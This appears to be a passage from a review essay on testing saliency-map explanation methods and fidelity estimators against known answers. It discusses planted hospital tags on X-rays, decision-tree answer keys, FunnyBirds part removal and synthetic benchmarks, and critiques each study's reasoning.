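However, part of the gradient's failure may come from how the right answer is defined. A network that looks for a box anywhere in the picture may be sensitive to blank pixels, because brightening them could start to form a box, but the answer key counts only visible objects as correct. For the conditional rule, it also leaves out the missing small box, even though the letter matters because that box is absent.

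The experiments also exposed a weakness in intersection over union, a common localisation estimator. It keeps only as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object contains, and measures how well they overlap with the object. If a map gives a score of 1 to each of the 100 pixels in the right box and 0.9 to each of the 100 pixels in a wrong one, the overlap is perfect, even though only 53 per cent of the total score falls on the right box. Kim and colleagues therefore preferred to measure the share of the total score that falls on the right box.

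### Hospital tags on X-rays

Yona and Greenfeld used pairs of photographs with planted distractors but judged the maps by eye. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a similar test on realistic images and measured the results numerically. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

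The test for reliance on the planted signal was to add it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the planted class. For a normal network, fewer than 10 per cent could switch.

They then used SSIM to compare each map with a reference map that marks only the tag. The table shows this similarity for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks shown the same tagged images. For the normal networks, a high value is a false alarm.

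| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, came closest to the known answer but also produced the worst false alarms. On the dog photographs, gradient maps resembled the tag-only answer more when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in such a map would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

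The correct explanation is less certain here than in the box experiments. If a network switches classes when the tag appears, it uses the tag, but it may also use the rest of the hand. A map that also highlights some bone may therefore be correct, and the similarity score would penalise it.

Adebayo and colleagues also considered a developer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. They compared the maps of the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the methods would not reveal the problem. But the gradient maps of hands did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The experiment did not compare two normal networks trained from different random starts, whose noisy gradient maps might differ just as much.

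Their study with 200 people supports the pessimistic conclusion more directly. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal. Without explanations, the median rating for these faulty classifiers was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been told what to look for. It was 2 only among participants who had been told what to look for and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a network depends on concepts that the user names.

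### A measure that hardly noticed noise

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested the similarity measure itself. They constructed an ideal explanation method for a network that tells hearts from ovals when one class carries a stripe. Its maps mark the stripe if the network relies on it and the shape if it doesn't. They also made a noisy version of these maps and another of pure noise.

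| Maps | Similarity to the known answer | EDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.823 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.702 |
| Pure noise | 0.965 | 0.512 |

The similarity measure ranked the maps correctly, but it gave the noise a score of 0.965, which would look excellent on its own. A similarity score therefore needs a random map's score for comparison. The X-ray scores were not necessarily inflated as much. Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM of almost zero between two random images, so the result must depend on how a tester scales the maps.

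Cardozo and colleagues propose an alternative, EDS, which trains a second classifier to tell from a map whether the explained network relies on the planted signal. They trained 100 networks that did and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each back for testing. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50 per cent is chance. For integrated gradients on pictures of simple 3D shapes with a planted square, the accuracy was 100 per cent, even on images that lacked the square and came from classes unrelated to it. People could see no sign in those maps that the network relied on the square.

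This result shows how much information maps contain, but EDS doesn't measure whether a map is right. A capable classifier would be just as accurate if the order of the scores in every map were reversed. On the same family of shapes as the toy task, real integrated gradients maps with a stripe scored 0.831 and the ideal maps scored 0.823, but an estimator of correctness should not score any map above the ideal ones.

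### Decision trees as an answer key

A decision tree predicts by checking one pixel after another against a threshold, so anyone can see which pixels it used. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained trees to predict a number calculated from the circles, squares and crosses in an image. One set of 52,000 images had black backgrounds and another had textured ones. For each of 2,000 validation images, the researchers gave a score to every pixel the tree had checked to make its prediction, and zero to all others.

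They treated these maps as perfect and ran four estimators on them. Faithfulness estimate works like faithfulness correlation but replaces one region at a time. Region perturbation is pixel-flipping applied to whole regions.

| Estimator | Value taken as perfect | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
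| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four estimators is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the results on textured backgrounds to the fact that the altered images don't resemble the training data.

The conclusion depends on the maps being perfect, and they probably weren't. The size of each pixel's score is the change in impurity when the tree checks that pixel. Impurity measures how mixed the training labels are at that point in the tree. Suppose the label is 1 if pixels 1 and 2 are both bright and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The tree checks pixel 1 and then pixel 2. For an image with both pixels bright, the impurity goes from 0.375 to 0.5 and then to 0, so pixel 1 gets a score of 0.125 and pixel 2 gets 0.5, although the label depends equally on both.

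But turning either pixel black changes the prediction from 1 to 0, so they matter equally. If the image has two more pixels that the tree never checks, the map is (0.125, 0.5, 0, 0) and the actual drops in the prediction are (1, 1, 0, 0). The correlation between them is 0.76, so an estimator that reported this value would be working properly.

The expected values for the other two estimators are also doubtful. Region perturbation is an average drop in the output, so its best possible value depends on how far the output can fall. Infidelity can reach 0 only if the scores are in the same units as the output, and impurity isn't. The experiment shows that the four estimators can't all be read as distances from a perfect explanation, but we can't tell from it how much of each shortfall is due to the estimator.

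### A stability test with random maps

The same group applied the idea to stability. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested max-sensitivity, which takes the largest change in the map, and a version that takes the average change. Lower values indicate greater stability. Both measures gave the expected 0.000 on a decision tree's maps, but they gave 0.011 and 0.010 on maps of random Gaussian noise, where the expected value was 1. The paper concludes that neither measure can detect a completely unstable explanation.

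The restriction to nearby images can't be the reason, contrary to the paper's explanation, because two independent noise maps differ by the same amount however close the images are. With 128 by 128 pixels, the typical distance between two such maps is $\sqrt{2 \times 128^2}$, about 181, and the printed formula doesn't limit it to 1.

A likelier cause is scaling. If the software divided this distance by the length of the image vector, with pixel values of up to 255, the result would be about 0.01. In that case both measures did register the instability, on a scale where 0.01 is a large value. They also met the minimum requirement of ranking the tree's maps above the random ones.

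Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that such a benchmark can only rule out estimators, since one that works on a simple model may still fail on a complex one. But ruling out an estimator also requires predicting its score correctly, which can be surprisingly hard.

### Removing parts of a bird

With a trained network, a tester can obtain an answer from the network's own behaviour. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the software can draw it again without any one of them. The importance of part $S_j$ is the resulting drop in the network's output:

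$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

The training images included birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an unusual input for the network. This removes the main objection to pixel-flipping and also answers the one about planted features. The second is answered because the answer comes from the network, so it remains valid even if the network has learned the wrong thing.

The formula can still miss a part that matters. Suppose a network can recognise a species from its beak or tail alone. Removing just one doesn't change the output, so both parts get an importance of zero. Removing them together would reveal the dependence, but testing parts together requires many more combinations.

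Using this answer to judge faithfulness estimators is also somewhat circular, because an estimator that removed the same parts, one at a time, would match it perfectly by definition. Testers can use the birds to check whether painting pixels black is an adequate substitute for removing a part cleanly.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the approach to other kinds of data. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. For tables, they used three features with 100 steps each and measured the effect of lowering one feature by one step. They compared the explanations from nine methods with the known answers.

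On the silhouettes, the two measures gave opposite rankings. Similarity takes the smaller of the two maps' scores at each pixel and adds these up. The other measure, a version of the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well a map separates important places from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Similarity | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
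| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the superpixels of LIME and KernelSHAP separate the bird from the background, which gives both methods a high AUC even if they pick the wrong part of the bird. So even when the answer is known, evaluators still have to choose how to measure an explanation's distance from it.

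In the tables, gradient maps reached a similarity of 0.980, far ahead of integrated gradients at 0.642. This was almost bound to happen. The effect of lowering a feature by one small step $h$ is

$$f(x) - f(x - h) \approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

which is the gradient times a constant. Integrated gradients explains the difference from a baseline of zero, a different question. Had the answer key set each feature to zero instead, the gradient would probably have lost its lead. For the linear rule with weights (8, 3, 5, −1), the one-step answer is the weights and the set-to-zero answer is the contributions.

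### From small models to large networks

Kim and colleagues have the best evidence on whether such results carry over to larger models. They repeated their experiments with the image networks VGG-16 and AlexNet and again found that the methods did worse on the rules with several objects. When they replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case results fell further, and no method came near the threshold even on the simple rules. They suggest treating a score on their benchmark as a rough upper bound for more realistic images.

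Stefanowski describes a similar pattern in Guidotti's experiments on models made of explicit rules, where explanation methods missed more of the relevant features as the number of features grew. So a method that fails on boxes and letters will probably not do better on X-rays.

The inference is weaker for estimators. None of these experiments tested the same estimator against known answers on both a simple model and a large network. Decision trees also differ from networks in ways that can affect an estimator's results. A tree's output jumps when a pixel crosses a threshold and otherwise stays constant, whereas a network's output usually changes gradually. A tree's explanation maps consist of a few scattered pixels, while those of convolutional networks tend to form regions. An estimator could therefore fail on a tree for reasons that don't apply to a network, or pass because the tree lacks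 a difficulty that a network would present.

A failure is easier to generalise if its cause is clear. Intersection over union ignores scores below its cut-off whatever model produced the map, so it will have the same weakness with a large network. The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.787 to 0.298 is harder to interpret, because the textured pictures had both a different tree and different backgrounds. To separate the two effects, a tester could keep one tree and change only the value that replaces the pixels.
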